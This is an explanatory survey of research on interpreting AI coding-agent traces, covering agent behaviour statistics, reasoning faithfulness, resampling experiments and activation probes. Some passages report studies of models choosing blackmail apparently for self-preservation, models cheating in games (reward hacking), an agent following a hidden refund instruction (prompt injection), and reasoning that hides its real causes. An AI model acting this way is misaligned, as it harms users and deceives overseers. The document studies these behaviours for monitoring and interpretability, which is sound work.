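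The two action logs are identical, with a read-to-edit ratio of 2.0 and a read-first share of 100%. But what the agent read affected the edit only in the first run. To tell the runs apart, someone would have to change the parser and run the agent again.

Even the first run shows only that the agent used the information, not that it opened the file to get it. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) planned to label the purpose of each document an agent opened, but gave this up because "inferring intent from a file read would be unfalsifiable".

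Researchers can use large collections of runs to answer an easier question, which is whether agents succeed more often when they read first. If reading gives an agent what it gives a programmer, it should usually help.

### Reading first in passing and failing runs

A March 2026 blog post reported an analysis of CoderForge-Preview, the public collection of 413,278 coding traces. One part of the collection contains only successful runs, so the comparisons come from the other 258,134 traces, mostly from a set of 77,169. The analysts tested more than 30 behaviours to see which distinguish passing runs from failing ones.

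The analysts first had to account for task difficulty, because hard tasks lead to longer runs and more failures. A simple comparison of passing and failing runs therefore mostly shows which tasks were hard. When the analysts paired passing and failing runs at random, the failing run had more shell commands 70% of the time. When both runs came from the same task, the figure fell to 53%.

They therefore paired each passing run with each failing run on the same task and kept the pairs in which the two runs differed on the behaviour. Concordance is the share of these pairs in which the behaviour appears in the run where the analysts expected it, so 50% is no better than chance.

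For example, suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Runs A and B pass, while C, D and E fail. The agent views the file before editing it only in A and E. There are six pairs of a passing and a failing run:

- In A–C and A–D, only the passing run viewed the file first, as expected.
- In B–E, only the failing run did.
- In A–E both runs did, and in B–C and B–D neither did, so these three pairs don't count.

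Concordance is 2 out of 3, or 67%. The real figures were much closer to 50%:

| Behaviour | Expected in | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing a file before editing it | Passing runs | 48.2% |
| Searching before editing | Passing runs | 47.5% |
| Testing between edits | Passing runs | 44.9% |
| Making the first edit within the first 15% of the run | Passing runs | 42.8% |
| Making many edits relative to views | Passing runs | 42.3% |
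| Using over 20% of early shell commands for tests | Passing runs | 56.7% |
| Repeating an identical command early | Failing runs | 59.6% |
| Editing three or more files early | Failing runs | 63.7% |

("Early" means in the first 30% of the run.)

#### Whether the pattern is "reversed"

The analysts call the first five results "reversed" and conclude that many good habits for programmers don't carry over to agents. That is much too strong for viewing and searching first. A concordance of 48.2% means that in 1,000 pairs that differ, the passing run viewed the file first in 482 and the failing run in 518.

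The analysts count a behaviour as a real signal only if its concordance is above 55%. The equivalent cut-off for a reversal would be 45%, and neither result is that low. They also describe another behaviour, editing after seeing an error, as "essentially neutral" at 47.7%, which is further from chance than 48.2%. A gap of two points might still be more than luck if there were enough pairs, but the post doesn't give the number of pairs for these two results. Viewing a file first seems to have made almost no difference.

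The results for early edits and for edits relative to views point away from the analysts' conclusion. Concordance is below 50% for both, which means that passing runs tended to wait longer before editing and to look at more for each edit. In pairs that differed on edits relative to views, the passing run looked at more per edit 57.7% of the time. That is slightly stronger than the 56.7% for early testing, which the analysts treat as one of their main findings. They may be right to advise against requiring agents to view files before editing, but their figures suggest that reading more per edit goes with success.

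The analysts attribute the supposed reversal to failing runs being longer, which gives patterns such as viewing and then editing more chances to occur. This is possible, but in pairs of runs on the same task, the failing run had more shell commands only 53% of the time, so it didn't usually have many more chances. A small excess might be enough to produce 48.2%, but then there is very little to explain. Measuring the share of edits that followed a read, instead of whether the pattern occurred, would settle the question by removing the advantage of long runs.

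They also suggest that an agent viewing a file is often repeating work, because it already has the contents in its context. This can be true when the agent views a file again, but usually not the first time.

#### Testing early and editing many files

The results on testing and focus best fit what a programmer would expect. Tests made up an average of 45% of early shell commands in passing runs and 36% in failing runs. Concordance for editing many files rose from 63.7% at three files to 71.4% at five, though the second figure is based on only 322 pairs. An agent that changes five files early may well not have found the bug.

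*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports a similar result for the coding agent SWE-agent. Its failures on 63 tasks that a rival system solved included long streaks of edits. It was more than twice as likely to make five or more edits in a row when it failed as when it succeeded. In the same paper, pass rates were higher when agents edited fewer files, perhaps because those problems were easier to pinpoint. That explanation can't fully account for the CoderForge result, which compares runs on the same task.

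The CoderForge analysts illustrate early testing with two runs on the same bug in a project called sepal_ui. In both, the agent makes a plan, then looks at the project folder and the README. In the passing run, it finds the tests, runs the failing one at step 7 and eventually edits a single file. In the failing run, it reads the test file at step 6 but doesn't run it. It then searches the code three times in a row and later edits several files.

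The failing agent read a lot before it acted, so anyone counting reads might have thought it careful. The passing agent probably learned something from running the test that it couldn't have learned from reading, namely how the code actually failed. But the analysts chose this pair as an illustration, and nobody re-ran the passing agent without the test result to see whether it would still have found the fix.

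### Agents that wait before editing

Mehtiyev and Assunção, who studied 19 agents on 500 real bugs, seem to reach a different conclusion about reading before editing. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more bugs (a correlation of 0.68), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78).

These relationships are much stronger than any in the CoderForge analysis, but they come from comparing different agents. Claude 3 Opus, the agent that always edited immediately, solved only 15.1% of the bugs, but it was also one of the older models in the study. A better model may both read first and fix more bugs without the reading causing the improvement. The CoderForge comparison of runs on the same task is less prone to this problem, though it can't show cause either. Neither the blog post nor Mehtiyev and Assunção's preprint has been peer reviewed.

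The size of a fix is a poor guide to how much an agent needs to know. The fact that each agent waits about equally long before small and large fixes is therefore weak evidence that it reads for some reason other than needing information. In the same study, 12 of the bugs needed changes to ten lines or fewer, and human annotators had estimated that each would take an hour at most, but all 19 agents failed on all 12. The best agents found the right file every time and edited it in ten cases, but they usually fixed the symptom instead of the cause.

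One of these bugs was in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some screens, a figure's resolution doubled every time a user saved and reloaded it. The fix was three lines in the code that saves figures. The best agent opened the right file and worked out that the resolution was doubling, but then changed four other files that control how figures appear on screen. By any of the usual counts, this agent read before it edited. It even seems to have understood a good deal of what it read, but it didn't come away with what the fix required. (A programmer could make the same mistake.)

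A stricter count would include only runs in which the agent had looked at something relevant. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which studies agents that repair software with a visual interface, records whether an agent had observed the relevant behaviour of the program before its first edit. In one set of 116 runs with edits, the agent had done so in 83 and had not in 32, and one case was unclear. This measure is closer to what a programmer means by looking first, but it still doesn't show that what the agent saw affected the edit.

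### Reading documentation

Programmers often look up how to write something in documentation and then write it. Gao and Chen looked for this sequence in 557 coding sessions that developers had chosen to share. Agents read documents 1,328 times in these sessions but edited code immediately afterwards only three times (0.2%).

The test is very strict, which makes that result less decisive. Reasoning counts as a separate event, so an agent that read a document, reasoned about it and then edited the code wouldn't qualify. After reading a document, agents reasoned next 24.5% of the time and read another document 27.0% of the time.

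Gao and Chen therefore also looked at the next three events. This time they counted searches for documents as well as reads:

| Within the next three events | After consulting a document | At other times | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits code | 23.2% | 22.1% | 1.33 (1.09 to 1.62) |
| Agent runs a test | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.60) |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval. The adjustment accounts for the stage and length of the session and the type of agent, among other things. The raw percentages show almost no link between consulting documents and editing code, while the adjusted figure shows a modest one. Gao and Chen call the link "unresolved", which seems right. The result for tests is clearer, since both measures show that agents were less likely to run a test soon after consulting a document.

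"Reading documentation" also meant something different for these agents than it usually does for a programmer. Of the 3,033 times an agent searched for, read or wrote documentation, 35.4% involved instruction files for agents, such as CLAUDE.md, and 25.1% involved plans and notes that agents had written for themselves. Only 1.3% involved API references, which explain how to use a piece of software and are the focus of most research on documentation.

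This is another reason not to conclude too much from the weak link with editing. An instruction such as "never change the database code" could affect every edit in a session, even if the agent makes no edits soon after reading it. Gao and Chen suggest that notes might serve as memory for agents whose runs are too long to fit in their context, but they didn't test this. The share for notes is also provisional, because a language model identified most of them and no person checked its labels.

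### Human and agent work on the same competitions

In *TraceML* (2026), Yan, Sun and colleagues compare people and agents working on the same seven competitions from the website Kaggle, where entrants try to build the most accurate machine-learning model. They collected 430 public histories of human work on these competitions and ran two agents, Codex and MLEvolve, on them. Codex revises a single solution, while MLEvolve keeps several candidate solutions going at once. Both agents used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model.

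| | People | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed direction | 25% | 9% | 58% |
| Versions that returned to an earlier approach | 9.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Drops in score from which the run recovered | 79.4% | 89.0% | 41.1% |

(The last two figures for people cover only those who finished near the top.)

A change of direction here means changing something basic, such as the underlying model or the way of checking results. After people did this, their scores tended to improve over the next three versions, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out.

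The bottom two rows show that one description can cover two different abilities. Both people and Codex "recover from setbacks", and Codex does so slightly more often. But people sometimes recover by reopening an approach they had abandoned, which Codex did once in 658 opportunities. Codex nearly always recovered by adjusting what it already had.

Ensembling, which means combining the predictions of several models, made up 19.7% of Codex's recorded actions, about twice the share for the strongest people. The strongest people mostly added new models to the combination, whereas 78% of Codex's ensembling edits only changed the weights of models already in it. For people, adding or changing a model raised the chance that the next version would improve by 6.4 percentage points, and changing only the weights lowered it by 5.8 points. For Codex, neither kind of edit affected that chance. Someone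 checking only whether an agent ensembles would miss these differences and rate Codex above the strongest people.

The comparison has serious limits. It rests on ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve runs. Codex's rate of changing direction was only 2.8% across all edits pooled together, but above 50% in two very short runs. Some people worked for weeks, while the agents had 12 hours. The public histories show only the versions people saved, so some of their work is missing. The exact percentages could easily change with more runs or a stronger model, though the contrast in how people and Codex ensembled is large.

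#### Telling an agent to work like a person

Yan and colleagues also wrote about a thousand tokens of planning advice based on what successful people did, and gave it to Codex at the start of a run and every 30 minutes after that. Changes that only adjusted ensemble weights fell about fivefold. Codex had almost never made small early edits, but with the advice it made them more often than the strongest people did. Scores improved in five of the seven competitions, and the differences in the other two were within the noise. Reminders on the same schedule without the planning advice didn't help.

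An agent can take a human-like step because someone told it to, which counts against inferring that it takes the step for the same reason a person would. The step can still be useful. The prompt also led Codex to imitate people without judgement in some cases. It told Codex not to check its work on a single held-out portion of the data, and Codex stopped doing so, though the strongest people still had such a check in about a quarter of their versions. Even with the prompt, Codex divided its effort differently from people overall.

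### Whether to use human words for what agents do

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop calling the text a model generates before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They think these words lead people to trust the text as a record of how the model reached its answer.

One of their examples is the "aha" that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes partway through a problem. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something. They argue that all that changes for the model is one more word in its input. This is a good reason not to assume that the model realised anything, though one extra word can still change everything it writes next.

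Their main evidence comes from small models trained to find routes through mazes. The training examples included the steps of A*, a standard route-finding method, which a program can check. The trained models often produced correct routes after invalid steps. The researchers then trained other models on examples whose steps came from a different maze, and these models did as well or better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps. This suggests that consistent steps can help a model even if they are irrelevant to the problem.

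The maze result doesn't show that the text in an agent's trace is also irrelevant. The maze models learned a narrow task from artificial examples, while a coding agent's model has learned from vast amounts of ordinary writing and has to respond to what its tools return. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that the text doesn't need to mean what it appears to mean, and that when it does, this may be a coincidence.

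They also treat tool calls differently from reasoning text. The software that receives a tool call must be able to interpret it, and the call's effects may be irreversible. An agent that requests a file and receives its contents has opened the file in the ordinary sense of the word. Their objection applies much more to the claim that the agent "wanted to understand" the file.

One defence of using human words is that a term is useful if it helps people predict what an agent will do. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) don't discuss this argument in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, but their results support it. They sorted the actions in 143,209 runs into types such as searching, reading and testing, and built a profile of each combination of model, software and settings. Using profiles from one set of projects, they could identify the same combination on a different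 set 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from differences in the tasks each combination attempted.

They also compared 60 pairs of agents with almost the same success rate. In 58 of them, the two agents differed on at least three of six measures of how they worked. When the researchers compared repeated runs of a single agent, they found this many differences less than 1% of the time. Words such as "explores" and "tests" therefore describe stable differences between agents that the success rate doesn't show. But Badertdinov and Golubev didn't look at the agents' reasoning, and we can recognise an agent by how much it reads without knowing why it reads.

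The reply also depends on which prediction someone has in mind. Calling an agent "careful" because it views files before editing them suggests that it will succeed more often, but the CoderForge figure of 48.2% doesn't support that. Calling an agent "unfocused" because it edits many files early has more support, since that behavior was associated with failure on the same task. The log is enough to establish that "the agent opened the parser before editing it", but "the agent checked the parser to find the cause" also claims a purpose, which nobody can confirm from the order of the actions.

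## Which steps in a trace affect what the agent does

An experiment can show whether opening a file affected what an agent did later, even when nobody can tell why the agent opened it. A step is causally relevant if changing or removing it would change the agent's later actions. Models generate text partly at random, so in practice a step is causally relevant if it makes some later action more or less likely.

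A step can be easy to read and still have no effect on what the agent does. In the date-test trace, the plan in step 1 is clear, but the agent would probably have opened the test and repaired the parser without writing it down. The garbled passage in step 4 may have determined which line the agent changed.

A step can affect what the agent does but give a false reason for it, which makes the step causally relevant but not faithful. For example, if an agent writes "I'll edit the parser, because the user likes small changes", writing this may make it more likely to edit the parser, even if the user's preference had nothing to do with the choice.

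### Stopping the reasoning early

To find out when a model settles on an answer, researchers can cut off its reasoning after each sentence and make it answer immediately. If the forced answers are B, B, C, C, C, the model switched to C at the third cut, and nothing it wrote afterward changed its answer. Jose used this method with a single cut to test QwQ's illegible text.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied this method to several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. The 32% seems to leave out changes that lasted only a sentence or two, and their figures for the separate tasks imply about 37% with those included.

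The average also hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Qwen3-4B never changed its answer | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) never changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a fixed set | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 9.9% |

These models tend to decide early when they choose a tool, but not when they do mathematics, where their answer nearly always changed at least once. Even in mathematics, about 40% of the reasoning came after the last change.

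Choosing a tool is the task most like an agent's work, but the test covered only the tool's name. An agent might settle on "open a file" immediately and still need its reasoning to work out which file. Datta and colleagues compared the wording of search queries and found that Qwen3-4B changed its query nearly half the time.

Reasoning after a model last switches its answer can still be useful. A model that checks a sum and finds it correct will keep its answer, but it might have changed it if the check had failed. Datta and colleagues could identify the last switch only because they had the whole trace. A simple classifier they trained to decide when to stop Qwen3-4B saved about 500 tokens per question and lost less than 2% in accuracy.

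*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) places the decision later, typically around the middle of the reasoning, after the agent has switched its preferred action six times on average. Agents committed to an action before their reasoning first named it as a choice in only 37% of decisions.

### Changing the text

Researchers can also alter a passage and let the model continue. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* with nine open models, using mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters or unrelated text at five points in the reasoning.

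The models usually still got the right answer, though early changes did more harm than late ones. They often flagged the problem with a phrase such as "wait" and then corrected it. With some kinds of inserted noise, this made the reasoning more than three times as long. An unchanged answer can therefore mean either that a step didn't matter or that the model did extra work to make up for losing it.

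When another model paraphrased all the reasoning up to a certain point, accuracy fell even though the meaning was kept. The paraphrases had removed many expressions of doubt, which seem to help models correct themselves. A tidier trace may therefore be worse for the model that continues from it.

The source of the new text also matters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied open models in an invented scenario where the models sometimes choose blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail when the sentences were handwritten or taken from other traces. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overwrote text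 that didn't fit what came before, so a crude edit can make reasoning look less important than it is.

### Letting the model continue many times

In resampling, the model writes the replacement for a sentence itself, so no outside text enters the trace. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) has a model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compares the final answers. From the first set, it counts only continuations that begin with a sentence clearly different in meaning from the original, because those that begin with nearly the same sentence reveal little about the original's importance.

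The importance of a sentence S is the distance between the two sets of answers:

importance(S) = D( P(answer | a different sentence) ‖ P(answer | S) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in Sullivan and Koller's definition of language drift. Suppose a question has two possible answers, 19 and 20. With the sentence in place, 80% of continuations reach 19 and 20% reach 20. With a different sentence, the figures are 40% and 60%. The importance is then

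0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 0.38

If the different sentence had given 78% and 22%, the importance would be only about 0.001. The measure doesn't show whether a sentence helps, since one that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as highly as one that corrects a mistake.

Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. At sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, and the correct answer, 19, became much more likely. Forcing the model to answer at that point would not show that the sentence mattered, because the model had chosen a better method but hadn't yet carried it out.

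Across all the traces, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had the most influence. In the test that used forced answers, calculations appeared to matter most. Both results can be right, because a calculation supplies the answer, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost certain. Readers who are short of time therefore have a reason to look first at plans and changes of direction.

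The evidence comes from only 20 traces on ten mathematics problems. Bogdan and colleagues picked problems the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If the model always solved a problem, few sentences could score highly, because the answer would rarely change.

A model may also repeat an idea later in the trace after a researcher removes it, which makes the removed sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. They applied this method to four open models in the blackmail scenario. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003, about the size of the two-point shift in the example above. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more influence.

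Writing the sentence about survival made almost no difference to what the models did, though most readers would probably take it as the explanation for the blackmail. Self-preservation may still be a motive, since it could influence a model that never mentions it.

### What changes when the model is an agent

An agent's actions change the files it works with, which makes reruns harder. To rerun the date-test agent from just before its first edit, a researcher has to restore the parser to its earlier state, or the agent will open a file that already contains the edit. Nobody can take back an email or a payment, so testing those steps requires a simulation.

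Reruns also diverge. One might edit the parser again, while another opens a settings file and finds information missing from the original trace. After a few steps there may be nothing matching the original step 7, so researchers usually have to compare outcomes. The number of runs also grows quickly. A typical CoderForge trace has about fifty turns, so rerunning it 100 times from each turn would take 5,000 partial runs, each with its own copy of the project.

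*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) lists five changes that researchers can make to a run: resampling an action, forcing a particular action, forcing a particular tool result, altering the context, or altering the model's policy (how it chooses actions). The paper favours resampling and rejects removing a step, because removal can put the agent in a situation it would never have reached.

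The step responsible for a failure may come before the action that does the damage. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a customer-service agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction to give a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. The refund call is the most visible mistake, but it follows from the decision a step earlier. Such steps are hard to find by reading alone. The paper reports that the best methods identify the responsible step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, the collection of failed multi-agent runs.

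*CausalFlow* (2026) changes one step of a failed run and re-executes everything after it. On four benchmarks, this turned a substantial share of the failures into successes. A success after the change is good evidence that the step could affect the outcome, but not that it caused the original failure. For example, if the date-test agent had run the tests after its second edit, it might have caught a mistake it made much earlier.

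#### Swapping an agent's reasoning

A small simulated file system makes reruns much easier. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small open models archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Background jobs kept locking and unlocking files. They reported which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history.

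When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each action. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%. The content of the reasoning mattered, since replacing it with the same number of dots gave no such benefit.

Mouseli and Moayedi then created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Neither Qwen3-8B nor Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file when the original reasoning was left in place. After the swap, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. But when the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. A test that altered one sentence at a time could have underestimated the effect of the reasoning as a whole.

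These results are compatible with the finding that models choose a tool before they reason, because the tasks are very different. A model can often pick the obvious tool without working anything out, whereas tracking a lock means combining several events. Reasoning seems to matter most when the model can't easily get the answer without it. One exception was that when a lock had changed since the start, swapping the reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, though it still redirected Qwen3-8B.

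Outdated reasoning can also lead an agent to make mistakes. In one test by Mouseli and Moayedi, Qwen3-8B's notes correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a background job locked it. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if it still had its notes, but in only 10 if it didn't. A compaction summary might mislead an agent in the same way, though the test didn't include one.

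### Changing the environment

Outsiders can't restart a commercial model partway through its hidden reasoning, but they can change the situation it faces. Gerson and Aditya did this in a two-week project on reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. They had GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro play chess and a larger version of tic-tac-toe against a computer opponent. The models could cheat, but they also had a legitimate way to win, because they could give up points for a hint.

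As hints became more expensive, all three models bought fewer and cheated more, in both games. In tic-tac-toe, a win earned 10 points and a loss took away 1. When a hint cost 11 points, winning with its help was no better than losing, and the models almost never bought one. Because the researchers set the price themselves, this is good evidence that the price of hints, the honest option, affected how often the models cheated. But price doesn't fully explain their behaviour. A model that cared only about points would have cheated even when hints were cheap, and Gerson and Aditya don't know why these models often didn't.

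The researchers also varied what happened before the official tic-tac-toe game. Both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one. When the prompt merely told o3 how a practice game had gone, the reported result made no clear difference to its cheating. So describing an earlier step to a model may be a poor substitute for having the model go through it.

Finally, they resampled whole actions in tic-tac-toe, restarting the run 20 times before an action and 20 times after it. In the four o3 runs they tested, the turning point was whether o3 tried to read its opponent's code or went straight to the practice game. Trying to read the code made cheating more likely, even though the attempt failed and o3 therefore couldn't have used anything in it. The hidden reasoning that led to the attempt may have mattered more than the attempt itself, but resampling whole actions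 can't separate their effects.

The reruns showed no clear turning point for GPT-5. That could be a real difference between the models, but 20 reruns are too few to detect small effects, since a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

### Decisions that never appear in words

At step 7 of the date-test trace, the agent edits the parser again without giving a reason. Real agents often act without giving a reason. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with 320 billion parameters, wrote no reasoning before about half of its tool calls, even at its highest effort setting.

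That figure comes from Sarfati's *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, published by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Sarfati tested whether the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, could predict that it was about to change an existing file.

The data came from 300 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the agent had only a command line. The agent issued 7,914 commands, 546 of which changed or deleted a file that had existed at the start of the run. Sarfati trained a linear probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a score, to predict these 546 commands. The probe scored the model's activations just as it began a tool call, before it had written any of the command.

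The main test used 350 calls from four projects that the probe hadn't seen in training. Half changed a file, and the other half were similar commands that didn't. AUROC measures accuracy here as the chance that the probe scores a random file-changing call higher than a random one that didn't change a file. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Calls | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 350 | Probe | 0.986 |
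| 194 with no reasoning | Probe | 0.978 |
| 156 with reasoning | Probe | 0.994 |
| The same 156 | Claude Sonnet 5, judging from the reasoning text | 0.893 |

The judge did fairly well, though the agent's reasoning was usually about what the code should do, not the act of changing a file. But the judge caught only 9.4% of the file changes at a setting where the probe caught 96.9% with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. That rate amounts to a single false alarm, because only 92 of the calls were harmless. The judge gave some of its highest scores to calls where the agent announced an edit in its reasoning but the edit failed, and these calls counted as harmless. A few of them could greatly lower the judge's catch rate at that setting, so the AUROC figures are a fairer comparison.

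On more than half of the test calls, the reasoning field was empty, yet the probe could already predict from the agent's activations what kind of command was coming. An empty field therefore doesn't mean the agent hadn't settled on what to do. The agent never broke an instruction to leave existing files alone, so the study couldn't test whether the probe would detect forbidden edits.

#### What a probe can't prove

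Sarfati's experiments only read the model's activations and did not change them. They show that a pattern inside the model predicts the edit, but the pattern could be a by-product of the decision or of something that usually accompanies it. For example, an earlier version of the probe reached an AUROC of 0.981 when the agent also had a dedicated editing tool, but knowing only which tool the agent would use next gave 0.959, so much of the probe's score could have come from the choice of tool.

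A model can also contain information that it doesn't act on. Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B without reasoning, and it answered questions about unchanged locks almost perfectly. Yet under the same condition, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were on files whose last stated value was "locked" and hadn't changed since. Someone who read the correct lock state from the model would have expected it to leave those files alone.

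Testing whether a pattern in a model's activations causes its decision requires changing the activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had generated any reasoning. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with the opposite decision reversed the model's choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. This is much stronger evidence than prediction alone that the early pattern affects the decision. However, an artificial push may affect a model in ways that its ordinary decisions don't, and 7% is a weak effect.

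Some decisions form later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that reasons about whether to intervene. Its decision was hard to predict through most of the reasoning and became clear only at the end (AUROC 0.976). For a version that decided without reasoning first, a probe could predict the decision from the start (0.997). GLM-5.3-Flash may fall in between, since Sarfati's readings were much weaker 16 tokens before the tool call than just before it. But that probe was trained at the later position, which may explain some of the difference.

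If the date-test agent had run on an open model, a probe of the model's activations might have predicted the second edit before the agent wrote it, but it wouldn't have shown whether the agent had found another bug or was undoing its first repair. On a commercial model, the user wouldn't have had access to the activations.

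## Whether a trace explains the agent's behaviour

Most people who want to know why an agent did something will read its reasoning and take the answer from there. The argument for doing so runs roughly like this:

1. The model wrote its reasons before it acted.
2. What a model does later depends on what it wrote earlier.
3. Therefore, the reasons it wrote are the reasons it acted.

Both premises can be true even if the conclusion is false. Suppose a programmer on the date-test project left a comment in the test file, "date bugs are usually in the parser". The agent opens the test, reasons about a missing time-zone offset, and edits the parser. The reasoning came before the edit and influenced it. But if the agent chose the parser because of the comment, and its reasoning never mentions the comment, a reader will miss a large part of the cause.

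A trace is faithful if the reasons given in it are the ones that produced the behaviour. Here the reader would see the same words whether the missing offset was a real reason alongside an unstated one or a justification for a choice that the comment had already determined.

### Whether the reasons came first

Reasoning comes before the action in the log, but this order doesn't show when the model chose the action. The probe experiments suggest that some models lean towards a tool call before they have written anything.

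In a 2025 study, Anthropic traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another and found a case of the model working backwards. The prompt contained a maths problem and a suggested answer of 4. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the model produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. A reader would see a calculation that arrives at 4, although the model had started from that answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) calls this kind of behaviour "a confabulation visible in the attribution graph but not in the text".

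The same study looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. It used two routes in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. The model gave this account after it had answered, so the case bears more directly on an agent's final report than on its reasoning.

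People do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. The shoppers weren't lying, and a wrong explanation from a model needn't be a lie either. (The parallel doesn't show that models and people go wrong for the same reason.)

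*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training rewards the answer and doesn't require a model's description of itself to be true. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues more optimistically that training searches for the reasoning that best helps the model reach a high-reward answer, so the text should contain thinking that helps. Both can be right, because text can help a model reach an answer while leaving out or misdescribing what determined it.

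### Whether later text depends on earlier text

The second premise has better support. When researchers swapped the reasoning between two agents' histories, the agents often moved a locked file they would otherwise have left alone. But what a model does next doesn't always depend on its written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 instead of the correct 13, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without mentioning the mistake. The correct value must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation.

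Even when the action does depend on the text, it may not depend on what the text appears to mean. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, with a test for each:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
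| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove the text, and see how performance changes |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the text, and see whether performance drops |

No single test catches all three, and the results can be ambiguous. Davies and Bearman take a drop after paraphrasing as a sign that the original wording contained a hidden code. But the drop that von Recum and colleagues found may have come from losing expressions of doubt rather than a hidden code.

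### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from adding cues to prompts. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using prompts that subtly favoured one answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, these prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models' reasoning was misleading about how they had reached their answers.

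Anthropic's version from 2025, by Chen, Benton and colleagues, is the best known. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later repeated it with other models. The procedure goes like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

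The models received six kinds of hint. One was a statement that an expert favoured a certain answer, and another was an answer key in the question's metadata (data about the question, such as its source). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Both models are now old. Young's figures are more recent and cover 12 open-weight models, which switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases overall, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of this rate.

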